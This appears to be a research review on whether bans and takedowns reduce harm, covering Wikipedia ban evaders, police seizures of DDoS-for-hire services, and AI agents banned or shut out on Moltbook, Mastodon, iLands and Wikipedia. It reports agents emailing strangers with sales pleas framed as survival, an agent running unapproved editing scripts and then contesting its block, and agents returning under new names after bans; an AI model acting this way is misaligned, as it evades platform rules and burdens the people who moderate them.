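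The second account lasted longer than the first in 32% of pairs. Many owners also came back more than once. The records contain 32,661 pairs, an average of nearly four detected returns per owner.

The study can't show what share of banned people return, because it includes only people whom moderators caught and banned again. It leaves out those who returned unnoticed or who returned and followed the rules. The true survival time of returning accounts is therefore probably longer than 3.5 days. The study cites a Reddit estimate that moderators there identify only 10% of people who evade bans.

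Owners known to have returned had also used their first accounts for much longer than other offenders had used theirs. The median banned account whose owner was not known to have returned had lasted four hours and made three edits. People may be more likely to come back if they have put more into the site, which would fit the condition for a profitable return. But moderators also have more to compare when an account has a longer history, so they may have recognised these owners more easily.

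To find returning accounts sooner, the researchers trained a program to judge an account from its first three edits. It would rank a returning account as more suspicious than a harmless newcomer about 85% of the time. But its mistakes could harm honest newcomers. The test contained about 57 harmless pairings for every one that involved a returning account, so a program that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless pairings would raise nearly three false alarms per returning account. The researchers say such tools should support human moderators and that nobody should face a penalty on suspicion alone.

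### Police seizures of attack services

Illegal services called booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20. When police seize a booter's web address, customers who go there see a police notice, but an operator who is not in custody can reopen under a new address. Like a banned user, the operator loses a known name and can replace it cheaply.

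*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attack numbers with a forecast based on the long-term trend and the time of year. Its main data came from decoy computers that record attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods. Its team included two people who had also worked on the Kiwi Farms study, and some who had helped the police test and rank the services before the seizures.

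| Action | What it removed | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | A marketplace and discussion area | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | The largest service at the time | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | Seven working services | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 48 services | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
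| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | 11 services | Not significant | – |

The action with the longest-lasting effect closed a section of a forum without seizing any booters. Collier and colleagues think it worked because users could no longer easily find or compare booters. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and later ones with the same name failed to catch on. Police had arrested the alleged operators of a large booter the month before the section closed, which may also have contributed to the fall in attacks.

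Some of the effects estimated up to 2018 may be coincidences, because the researchers first identified periods when attacks fell well below the forecast and then looked for events that might explain them. Almost any dip has some event near it. However, the totals that booters published on their own websites fell at the same times. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks also fell clearly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia, where an operator has less reason to fear extradition.

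*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found less benefit from the December 2018 seizures, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two network providers. Less traffic went to the poorly secured machines that amplify attacks, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of attacks fell significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study covered too few months to account for seasonal changes. In two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used, attacks had also fallen significantly around Christmas 2021, without any seizures, so the 20–40% fall in 2022 is probably the most that the police action could have achieved.

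### How many services came back

In the December 2022 action, police seized about half of the booters then operating and arrested seven people. Of the 48 seized services, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Among the 23 that did not return, two operators openly gave up, and one of them wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable. Vu and colleagues can't separate the effect of losing an address from the effect of fearing arrest.

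In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. The first seizures had probably driven out the less committed operators and left the determined ones. Repeated account bans filter users in the same way, so a high rate of return after a later ban doesn't prove that the first ban failed.

The services that returned after the first action took 66 hours on average, and the second action came 142 days after the first. A service on that schedule would be open about 98% of the time, or about 91% if it were seized every month. The seizures could hardly reduce the time these services were open, but they did reduce the number of visits. Before the December 2022 seizures, the seized addresses together had 20,000–25,000 visits a day, as estimated by a web analytics company. Two weeks after the seizures, their replacements had about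 5,000. The paper describes this as a fall of 80–90%, although its rounded figures imply 75–80%. After the second action, the newest addresses had almost no visitors.

The returning operators had lost most of their visitors, but attacks were back at their earlier level after about six weeks because customers could buy elsewhere. About a quarter of the visitors to seized addresses tried more than one of them, which suggests that they already knew several booters. Two large services that had reported over half of all attacks survived both actions, and small new ones accounted for much of the recovery. Displacement had cancelled the reduction, which means the displacement ratio was about 1.

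After the 2018 seizures, two of the three largest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. The number of attacks began growing again in March 2019, when one of the seized services returned under a similar name. A sudden influx of displaced customers sometimes overwhelmed smaller services.

Police also tried to make customers distrust new services. Before the December 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that such attacks are illegal. Easily replaced names, the problem Friedman and Resnick described, now hurt the sellers, because customers could not tell a returning operator from the police. The fake sites received 7,001 visits over two months, but interest faded after about a week. HackForums members warned each other about the traps, and their discussions showed more fear of arrest than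 five years earlier. It is unclear whether this reduced attacks.

Reducing demand may help more than removing suppliers one by one. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements that warned people in Britain searching for booters that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged people who had never used a booter. Growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

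Some operators have kept going for years. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser in September 2026, having already seized another web address linked to it in 2022. Security experts cited by Greig say the service had more than 550,000 users. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands of attacks launched through it, whereas Greig reports hundreds since 2022. With almost four years between seizures, the service would have had plenty of time to earn back the price of even an expensive new address.

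## What has happened when AI agents were shut out of a platform?

AI agents lost access to platforms several times in 2026, though never quite as Reddit's users did. A security failure locked every agent out of Moltbook, a forum built for them, for about two days. Administrators of servers on the social network Mastodon suspended individual agents. People who kept getting email from agents on the iLands platform gained a way to unsubscribe. Moltbook soon became busier than before, and the other agents already had accounts elsewhere or could get them. No one tracked the same agents across platforms, so these cases are better evidence on whether agents can return than on how many do.

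### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with topic forums, comments and votes, but only AI agents are supposed to write there. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. The software fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server at set intervals, and the agent carries out the steps, such as reading new posts and commenting on one.

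Registering an agent took a single request to the server, and the owner was then supposed to confirm it by email and with a post on X. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the security company Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person. A Wiz researcher told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes.

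Most of these accounts were never active. Ayan (2026) collected two months of data for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* and found about 175,000 agents, or 12% of the registered total.

It is less clear how many people ran the active agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of which had only one agent. The researchers conclude that nobody was running agents in bulk. But one person can open many X accounts, and 98.8% of the linked accounts still had the default profile picture. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found signs of bulk registration. Of 22,020 agents active in the first ten days, 31% belonged to groups of agents with nearly identical names, often differing only by a number. The largest group had 167 agents.

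### Harmful posts in ordinary forums

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model rated 18.3% of them harmful.

| Category | Share of posts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 12.9% | False authority, appeals to fear, demands for obedience |
| Toxic | 3.7% | Harassment, insults and hate speech |
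| Malicious | 1.5% | Scams, password theft, commands that could compromise an owner's computer |

The figure for manipulative posts is the least certain. When experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad.

On Moltbook, harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about trading, software tools and automation. On Reddit, by contrast, members of the forums that were closed had used slurs more than twice as often there as on the rest of the site. A single general forum held 63% of all Moltbook posts, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so closing it would also have removed a great deal of harmless writing.

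The harm was concentrated in a few accounts. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model rated all of these as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts in the 10a Labs data. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to compare 2.5 million posts and comments with examples people had labelled, and rated 27.6% as harmful. Ten of the 30,528 authors had written a fifth of the harmful material. Banning a few accounts would therefore have removed a lot of harm at first, but their owners could have registered new ones almost at once.

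Moltbook's agents barely moderated each other. Reddit users can hide bad comments by downvoting them. Moltbook has the same buttons, but its 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The ten most harmful authors received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this to the checklist, which for most of the period told agents to comment but not to vote. They found that agents followed the listed steps and largely ignored general advice, such as a request to upvote good posts.

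The word lists used in the Reddit studies would have missed most of this harm. Ayan searched 815,735 conversational posts for racist and homophobic slurs and found 105 matches.

### The shutdown of February 2026

Moltbook had left its database open to anyone who found a key in the website's code. An intruder could read private messages and take over any agent. The site went offline, and when it returned, the agents' old login credentials no longer worked, so each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. For a short time, the shutdown had the same effect as banning every agent's account, though it had nothing to do with harmful content.

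Li says the site was offline for 44 hours, until 13:25 UTC on 3 February, but the paper contains two different start dates. One is 17:35 on 31 January, which would make the outage 68 hours long, and the other is 1 February, which fits the 44 hours. The later date is more likely, because 10a Labs recorded posts as late as 20:53 on 31 January. Li nevertheless ends the "before" period of the analysis at the earlier time. Li's data also include comments dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

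Li wanted to distinguish agents that followed their schedule from agents that a person was prompting. The test measures how regularly each agent posted:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents with a score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

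### Which agents returned first

Li gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first after the shutdown. In one, human-influenced agents led the return, making up 87.7% of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart, compared with 36.9% overall (the paper elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%). In the other, scheduled agents resumed before people did because they needed no reconfiguration. Li uses this second account to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% from 3 to 6 February. That explanation can't be right if every owner had to reconnect their agent.

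Both results may come from the way Li measured irregularity. An agent that posted before and after the shutdown has a gap of about two days in its record. Suppose it posted exactly every four hours for four days, fell silent for 48 hours, and then resumed the same schedule for four more days. Its score would be 1.27, so Li would class it as human-influenced. The 47.9% comes from a separate calculation that covers only a few days at a time and excludes the long gap, so the same agent would score 0 and count as autonomous.

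On 5 February, during the study, Moltbook also shortened the interval between an agent's visits from several hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly, posting every four hours for five days and then every half hour for another five, would still score 1.24.

Automated agents can also act at irregular intervals for other reasons. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in early March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but they typically acted less than four minutes apart, much too fast for a person to be directing each step. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence of human involvement, and it remains unclear which kind of agent returned first.

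### Agents that never reappeared

Li classed 629 agents as autonomous, and 474 of them (75%) were not seen posting again. The 474 cannot be read as the number lost in the shutdown, because Li classified the agents using posts up to 5 February, two days after the restart, and then looked for new posts only until 10 February. Some of the 474 may have joined after the restart, and some may have posted again after 10 February. Agents that survived the shutdown were also less likely to be classed as autonomous, because the gap in their record would usually have raised their score above the 0.5 cutoff.

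Li thinks many of the missing agents were experiments that their owners had abandoned. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data support this. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped before the last two days of a 40-day period. Losing three quarters of a group within a few days was therefore not unusual on Moltbook.

The same data may contain better evidence that the shutdown drove some agents away. The largest group of agents to fall silent for good did so around 1 and 2 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a wave of new agents that did not last, and they do not discuss the shutdown. But the data would look the same if many owners had never reconnected their agents after the shutdown.

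An owner could also have registered a new agent with the same instructions instead of reconnecting the old one. Li tracked account names, so this would look like one agent disappearing and an unrelated one arriving. After Li's first observation period, 37,130 agents posted for the first time, 78 times as many as the 474 that vanished, and it is unknown how many of them were old agents under new names. Li also did not look for the missing agents on other platforms.

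The shutdown did not reduce Moltbook's total activity for long. By Ayan's count, comments peaked at 4.4 million on 5 February and posts at 371,221 on 9 February. But 96% of the 9 February posts were non-conversational, mostly short commands to create units of a digital currency, which an outside service then credited to the posting agent.

### Hostile posts after the restart

Li also compared how often certain themes appeared before the shutdown and after the restart.

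| Theme | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Agents writing about "my human" | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Crustafarianism, a mock religion | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |

The share of anti-human posts fell by 86%. Li concludes that people had been prompting these posts and did not resume after the restart. But the share of every theme fell, which would also happen if currency commands flooded the site while agents wrote about the themes as often as before. The share of posts about consciousness fell by a factor of 2.5. If growth in other posts caused all of that fall, the share of anti-human posts still fell by a further factor of about three.

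It is hard to tell how much the currency commands affected Li's figures. Li collected 226,938 posts from the whole fortnight, fewer than Ayan found for 9 February alone, so Li's collection must be missing many posts.

Li's search terms also missed some hostility. One of the spam campaigns of 31 January repeated the slogan "No more humans" in 5,295 posts. These posts contain none of the anti-human phrases Li searched for, so the 0.43% probably leaves them out.

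### The flood of comments

The shutdown did not stop the most prolific commenters in Li's data. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li collected up to 5 February. Of their comments with a usable date, 99.8% appeared on 5 February, two days after the restart. The accounts had written a few comments on 31 January, so their operator had apparently reconnected them under the same names.

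Li infers that one person ran all four, because their comments on the same post typically appeared 12 seconds apart. But Li acknowledges that the unusually varied wording of the comments could point to several operators.

The 32% overstates these accounts' share of the site's comments because Li had collected only some of the comments. Ayan's total for 5 February implies that the four accounts wrote about 3% of that day's comments. They still averaged almost 30,000 comments each. Moltbook's instructions had limited agents to 100 comments a day since 31 January, so the site evidently wasn't enforcing the limit on these accounts.

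After 5 February the four accounts nearly stopped commenting, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes this to an intervention by the platform, but in the body of the paper Li says only that the accounts shut down. Li also began collecting comments mainly from busy posts at that point, which may have affected the share.

Other accounts filled part of the gap. Two of them, ClaudeOpenBot and FiverrClawOfficial, wrote about 15,000 comments in total, a ninth as many as the original four. But ClaudeOpenBot was already active on 5 February, so it may not have been a replacement. Another 174,282 comments in Li's data have no author's name, which makes it impossible to calculate a displacement ratio.

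### Limits that Moltbook added later

On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the average new agent's first-day activity then fell by 88%, from 33 actions to four. The limit resembles the waiting period that can make fast account bans effective.

The limit may not have caused most of this fall. According to Ayan, 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February, when nearly all posts were currency commands. Agents that had joined only to issue such commands would have written few comments anyway. The average number of first-day posts hardly changed, falling from 3.8 to 3.6. This is still above the limit of three, which suggests that some agents exceeded it.

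Moltbook came closer to banning a harmful activity from one forum on 14 February, when it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general forum. Over the next week, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But other posts in the forum also fell, by about 79% based on the shares that Zerhoudi and colleagues report. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day, so by this comparison the rule prevented only about 940 a day, or 18% of those expected.

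Cryptocurrency's share of the forum later fell to 15%, then rose to 53% after Moltbook changed its rules again on 25 February. The new rules made agents solve a puzzle before a post became visible, but also let them follow other agents more freely. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters got past the puzzle or took advantage of the looser rules on following. The researchers did not measure whether cryptocurrency posts had moved to other forums in the meantime.

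### Suspensions on Mastodon

Mastodon consists of many independently run servers. Members of different servers can usually read and reply to each other's posts, but each server's administrators decide who may have an account there. Losing an account on one server therefore doesn't remove an agent from the whole network.

In March 2026 an AI agent named Andy described its own suspension in *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*. Andy reports that the server mastodon.social cited a rule against generative AI accounts, although the agent's profile was openly marked as a bot. The post claims that Andy still had accounts on seven other servers and that most of them accepted the agent, but it confirms only one working account, on toot.wales. Three accounts were waiting for a test designed to keep out automated sign-ups, and Andy could not log in to the other three.

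Andy did not migrate after the suspension, because all seven accounts already existed. It resembled the co-active users who were already writing on two sites, and its operator did not need to replace the lost account to stay on the network. However, an agent cannot always replace an account on its own, since Andy needed a person's help to pass the test on the three other servers. All of this evidence comes from the agent's own description.

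Server administrators may also have to keep dealing with an agent after they reject it. On 7 September jaz (2026), an administrator of toot.wales, described an agent that had tried to create an account there. After being suspended, the agent appealed, arguing that it had done nothing the server's policy prohibited, and emailed the server's help line. Nothing links this agent to Andy. People appeal suspensions too, but an operator can have an agent write appeals with almost no effort, while an administrator has to spend time reading them.

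Szell (2026), an administrator of another server, datasci.social, wrote on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks and blamed AI bots. Szell doesn't give the number of attempts, which could have risen from two a week to about 22. The post also doesn't show that any of the bots were returning after a ban. In response, the server added a rule that only humans may join, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it.

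### iLands and its unwanted emails

iLands lets people create AI agents and provides the computing power to run them. No source links the Mastodon accounts to iLands, whose agents became known for sending unwanted emails. The agents have to pay for their own computing with tokens, a unit of credit worth about a tenth of a cent. The founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a public statement that iLands had more than 27,000 agents, which spent an average of 230 tokens a day, or 23 cents. New agents started with enough tokens to last between 13 and 43 days at that rate.

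The agents can earn more by selling services, and many looked for customers by email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages in three days, offering research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week. An average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, so a single $20 sale would cover almost three months, and emailing strangers could pay off even if very few replied.

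Some messages presented these sales as a matter of survival. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. Tang's statement suggests that the danger was smaller than such messages implied. Only 173 agents had run out of tokens, agents that ran out could recover, and the company was paying much of the agents' running costs.

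Yun also wrote that it had not approached one publication because that publication had a policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, a published rule can keep some agents away even if nobody enforces it. But Yun went on to email other publications to ask for work.

Tang apologised for the emails and said the company had found no sign that iLands or any person had directed them. iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed could block all emails from the platform. A platform-wide block matters because someone who blocked only one agent could still get emails from thousands of others. In mid-September the company was still considering limits on how many emails agents could send and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. No published count shows whether the number of emails fell.

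A month later, at least one iLands agent was looking for work on another site. On 12 October favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, identified itself as an iLands agent and invited readers of a programming site to send it claims to check. It said this differed from emailing strangers because it was writing where people came looking. According to Tangermann, iLands had announced in August that more than 700 of its agents had their own accounts on X. Agents were therefore already using other sites before the new unsubscribe link, so the post is not good evidence that the link pushed them there.

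## Which findings about people carry over to AI agents?

Human communities shrank after bans partly because returning took effort, readers stayed behind and members lost touch with each other. A finding about people should hold for AI agents only if its cause also applies to them. The evidence on agents comes mostly from Moltbook and small experiments, and no study has followed the members of an agent forum after it closed.

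### The effort of starting again

Among banned Wikipedia editors who came back, the median took almost five days to return. Registering takes minutes, so most of that delay was probably reluctance to start over. The operator of an AI agent has much less to redo. Li describes how a Moltbook agent's personality is stored in a text file, from which the operator can start an identical agent under a new name. The new agent's posts also take the operator almost no effort. When replacing an account takes minutes, banning accounts sooner hardly reduces the time the operator is present.

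Returning after a ban still takes some effort when a platform requires something that software can't easily provide, such as the sign-up tests on Mastodon that Andy needed a person to pass. Without such obstacles, operators of banned agents are much less likely than banned human users to give up because returning is tiresome.

### Losing an audience

A ban separates an author from their readers, which limits the harm and may also remove the author's reason to post. The reduction in harm should carry over to AI agents, because having fewer readers limits the harm a post does whether a person or a program wrote it. The loss of motivation should carry over only to agents that respond to attention.

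Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this with Moltbook posts from before 9 February. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. They weren't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores.

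*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion using data from all of February. The most popular agents published about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, and 71% of the 9,214 agents tested wrote posts that were less like their profile descriptions after that point. But if an agent's most upvoted post comes early, most of its posts will come afterwards even if upvotes have no effect. Also, 57% of the posts were commands to create a digital currency, which resemble hardly any agent's profile. An agent that started posting these commands after its most upvoted post would therefore seem to have changed because of the upvotes.

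The study by Li, Li and Zhou is the better test of whether votes shape what agents write, though it does not cover how often they post. Operators, especially those with something to sell, can also react to votes that their agents ignore.

A banned agent's replacement would lose its followers, but it may not have to wait long for replies from other agents. In the data used by Li, Li and Zhou, which exclude the most heavily repeated posts, 81% of posts received at least one comment.

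### Friends and leaders

Some human communities survived a move because members rebuilt old ties, as QAnon followers did on Voat, or because leaders set up a new site.

Moltbook's agents had few ties to rebuild. Li counted a link from one agent to another whenever the first had commented on the second's post. Only 1.09% of the 68,207 links were mutual, compared with the 20–30% that Li gives for human social networks. The true figure is probably higher, because Li had only some of the site's comments and could identify a mutual link only if they included one from each agent. Feng and colleagues had seven times as many comments and found that 2.9% of links were mutual. Both estimates are far below the human range, but that range describes social networks in general, not comments between strangers on a forum.

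Most agents apparently met through the feed of new posts. In 85.9% of first contacts, an agent commented on a post with fewer than ten upvotes, and in only 0.8%, one agent mentioned another by name. Li could not see how agents found posts and inferred from the low upvote counts that they had used the feed. The result isn't explained by the four accounts that flooded the site with comments after the shutdown, although they also favoured such posts. Li's figures imply that the share of first contacts made on these posts was already about 83% before the shutdown, when the four accounts were hardly active.

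No lasting leaders emerged either. Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other prominent agents, and the names at the top kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen drew comments, but only one drew recommendations of users or posts that existed. However, their data cover less than two weeks, while the leaders of r/The_Donald had years to become known.

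Toxic agents may also be less likely than toxic people to seek each other out. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper, another social network for AI agents, where 9,813 agents had written at least one toxic post. It found that toxic agents were less separated from other agents than toxic users are from other users in human networks.

A ban would therefore destroy few friendships in a community like Moltbook, and losing them would do little to weaken the community. If the agents all read the same feed, they could gather around a new post the next time they check the site, without needing a leader. An operator with many agents could also move them all by changing one instruction. But the platform can stop recommending such posts in its feed, whereas it can't control friends who keep in touch elsewhere.

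### Taking on the tone of a new forum

After Reddit's 2020 bans, members of the closed forums gradually used fewer slurs elsewhere on the site, perhaps because they were losing the habits of those forums. AI agents seem to adapt differently.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook forums for 18 weeks. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the posts were. Agents that were active for at least ten weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts, however, already resembled the forum they had chosen, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another forum picked at random. Agents whose posts fitted the forum stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

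The researchers conclude that forums attract and keep agents that already fit in, rather than changing them. If so, moving harmful agents to a milder forum would not improve them. But the similarity score largely reflects what a post is about. One of the largest differences was in a forum about a digital currency, where first posts would be about that currency. An agent could also adapt by reading the forum before its first post, in which case the researchers would find no gradual change.

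Experiments show that agents can adapt this quickly. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) created 200 pairs of discussions between agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had the same neutral instructions in both. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, these agents scored 0.27 higher in the hostile discussions when they saw the whole conversation, and 0.17 higher when they saw only the message they were answering.

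*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated forums. A post's toxicity had a correlation of 0.39 with the toxicity of its replies. When the researchers put the five most toxic agents in a group with the least toxic one, the agents became more toxic than they had been in the full forum.

Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts on Moltbook were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The posts' topics may explain some of this difference. Most hostile comments received no reply, so arguments rarely continued.

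The influence seems to end with the conversation. Li, Li and Zhou found that after an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier posts had been. The comparison measures subject more than tone, but it fits the idea that agents respond to the text in front of them and do not form habits.

Research on factual answers also suggests that the text a model reads affects its answers more than whether other agents are present. Studies reviewed in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that language models often adopt a majority's answer, and do so more as the majority grows. But repeating a claim can also change a model's answer, even with no other speaker involved. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that invented agreement from other agents can change answers too.

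An agent that became hostile because of the posts it read should therefore improve as soon as it reads milder ones, much faster than a person would. It could get worse again just as quickly. An agent instructed to be hostile has no such reason to change. The benefit of closing a forum therefore depends on how many of its agents were hostile because of the posts they read, which nobody has measured.

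### Correction by other members

After Reddit banned forums in 2015, moderators and established members of other forums may have restrained the users who arrived from the banned ones. Agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted, but they sometimes objected in comments.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) searched 39,026 posts for instructions, using words such as "must", "run" and "steps", and found such words in 18.4% of them. These posts received a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, and insults were rare in both groups.

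*Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, estimated the size of the effect. When instructional language rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a reply was corrective rose by 13.6%. If 10% of replies were corrective before, about 11.2% would be afterwards. The word list doesn't distinguish a dangerous command from a recipe, so the study doesn't show that agents object to harm in particular.

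Corrections had little visible effect on the agents that received them. Instructional language was not significantly less common in their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions than in their other posts and comments. In 32 discussions, such language usually became less common after the first correction, but the researchers had chosen discussions where it was already present, so some decline was likely anyway.

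Agents also complained when currency commands flooded Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 305 such complaints, some from forums that had received none of the commands. The site had almost 600,000 commands, so there was about one complaint for every 2,000. The agents could describe a rule, but they had no moderator to enforce it. A forum of agents would probably restrain newcomers less than Reddit's forums did.

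### Grievance

Anger at a ban is one possible reason why co-active users became more toxic on Reddit.

An agent can write as though it has a grievance. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running automated editing scripts without approval. Gizmodo reports that the agent's blog called the block "Fair" but complained that it came without warning. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another post objecting to editors' questions about whether the agent had chosen its own subjects. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent also filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

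These posts don't show that the agent's behaviour hardened. The model may have been imitating the many complaints about unfair treatment in the human writing it learned from, or the operator may have encouraged the posts. A ban can affect an agent's later behaviour only if some record of it remains in the agent's memory or instructions, and an operator could start a new copy without that record.

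The Moltbook agents that received critical replies showed no sign of a backlash, but a critical reply is much milder than a ban. No study has compared how agents behave before and after their own accounts are banned. The human findings may apply to the agents' operators, who are people. An operator angry about a ban could write more hostile instructions or start more agents.

### Operators who lose interest

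A person who gets bored with a forum stops posting, but an agent on a schedule can continue after its operator has stopped paying attention, as long as the software runs and someone pays the bill. A ban could therefore be very effective against neglected agents if returning requires action from operators who no longer check on them. This may be why some agents never came back after the Moltbook shutdown, although many agents there soon stopped posting anyway.

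Operators who earn money from their agents, or who want to hurt someone, have more reason to persist after a ban. They can also automate their agents' return, so that it no longer depends on their attention. Dropout rates from human forums are a poor guide to what these operators would do, because many members of those forums were casual visitors.

### Instructions and memories that outlast an account

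A person who returns under a new name brings their habits along but can't be copied exactly, whereas an operator can copy an agent's instructions to a thousand accounts. Those accounts need not have interacted with each other or posted in the forum that the platform closed.

Shared instructions can spread a phrase across many agents. Li traced "my human", a common phrase in Moltbook posts before the shutdown, to an instruction file that the platform supplied to agents. The file included a suggestion to write about how they had helped their human that day. Some agents would probably have used the phrase anyway. But closing the forums where it was common would have left the file in place, while changing the file might have affected thousands of agents at once.

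Harmful content can also survive in the memory of agents that only read it. Many agents save summaries of long conversations and read them again later. Wang and colleagues tested whether hostility survives this process by showing each agent, in some discussions, a running summary as well as the message it was answering. After a hostile start, the summaries had an average toxicity of 0.085, and none reached 0.5, the level at which a filter would normally flag them. Yet the replies averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 after a constructive start.

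Part of that difference came from the message the agents were answering, as the difference was 0.097 when they saw only the summary. A second measure, average toxicity across all later messages, rose by just 0.012 with the summary alone, so the summary's overall effect may be small. The effect also varied between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the difference on the first measure was only 0.015 even when agents saw both the summary and the message.

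The researchers then tried removing the hostility at different stages. Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the difference from 0.140 to 0.086. Rewriting hostile messages before they entered the summary reduced it to 0.0006. The second method also removed the hostile messages from the conversation, which probably explains part of its success.

By the time a platform bans an agent and deletes its posts, other agents may have summarised them. The platform can't delete summaries stored on those agents' owners' computers. People also remember what they read on a closed forum, but an agent rereads the stored text word for word, and its operator can copy that text to other agents. Wang and colleagues report that experiments have shown malicious instructions can spread between agents through stored text.

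It is unclear how often this happens on Moltbook. Li, Han and colleagues think its agents have no explicit memory of their own past, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the site's distinguishing features. Memory may differ from agent to agent, because owners configure their own software.

### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Researchers can ban simulated users as often as they like, which they can't do on a real platform. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) modeled how three hateful posts and one harmless post spread on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Each post had reached about 2,200 to 3,900 accounts through reposts. Software inferred a profile for every account, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely that user was to repost. The simulation then used that probability to decide at random whether the user reposted.

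Huang tested four measures. One removed the 10% of accounts that had engaged most with toxic content.

| Measure | Hateful posts | Harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of accounts | 7.5–12.9% less spread in two dense networks, more in a sparse one | 5.7% less |
| Delay the post by six hours | 42% less on average | 13% less |
| Allow only direct reposts of the original | 11.7% less | 74% less |
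| Add a warning label | 29–48% more for one post, little change for another | Mostly little change or slightly less |

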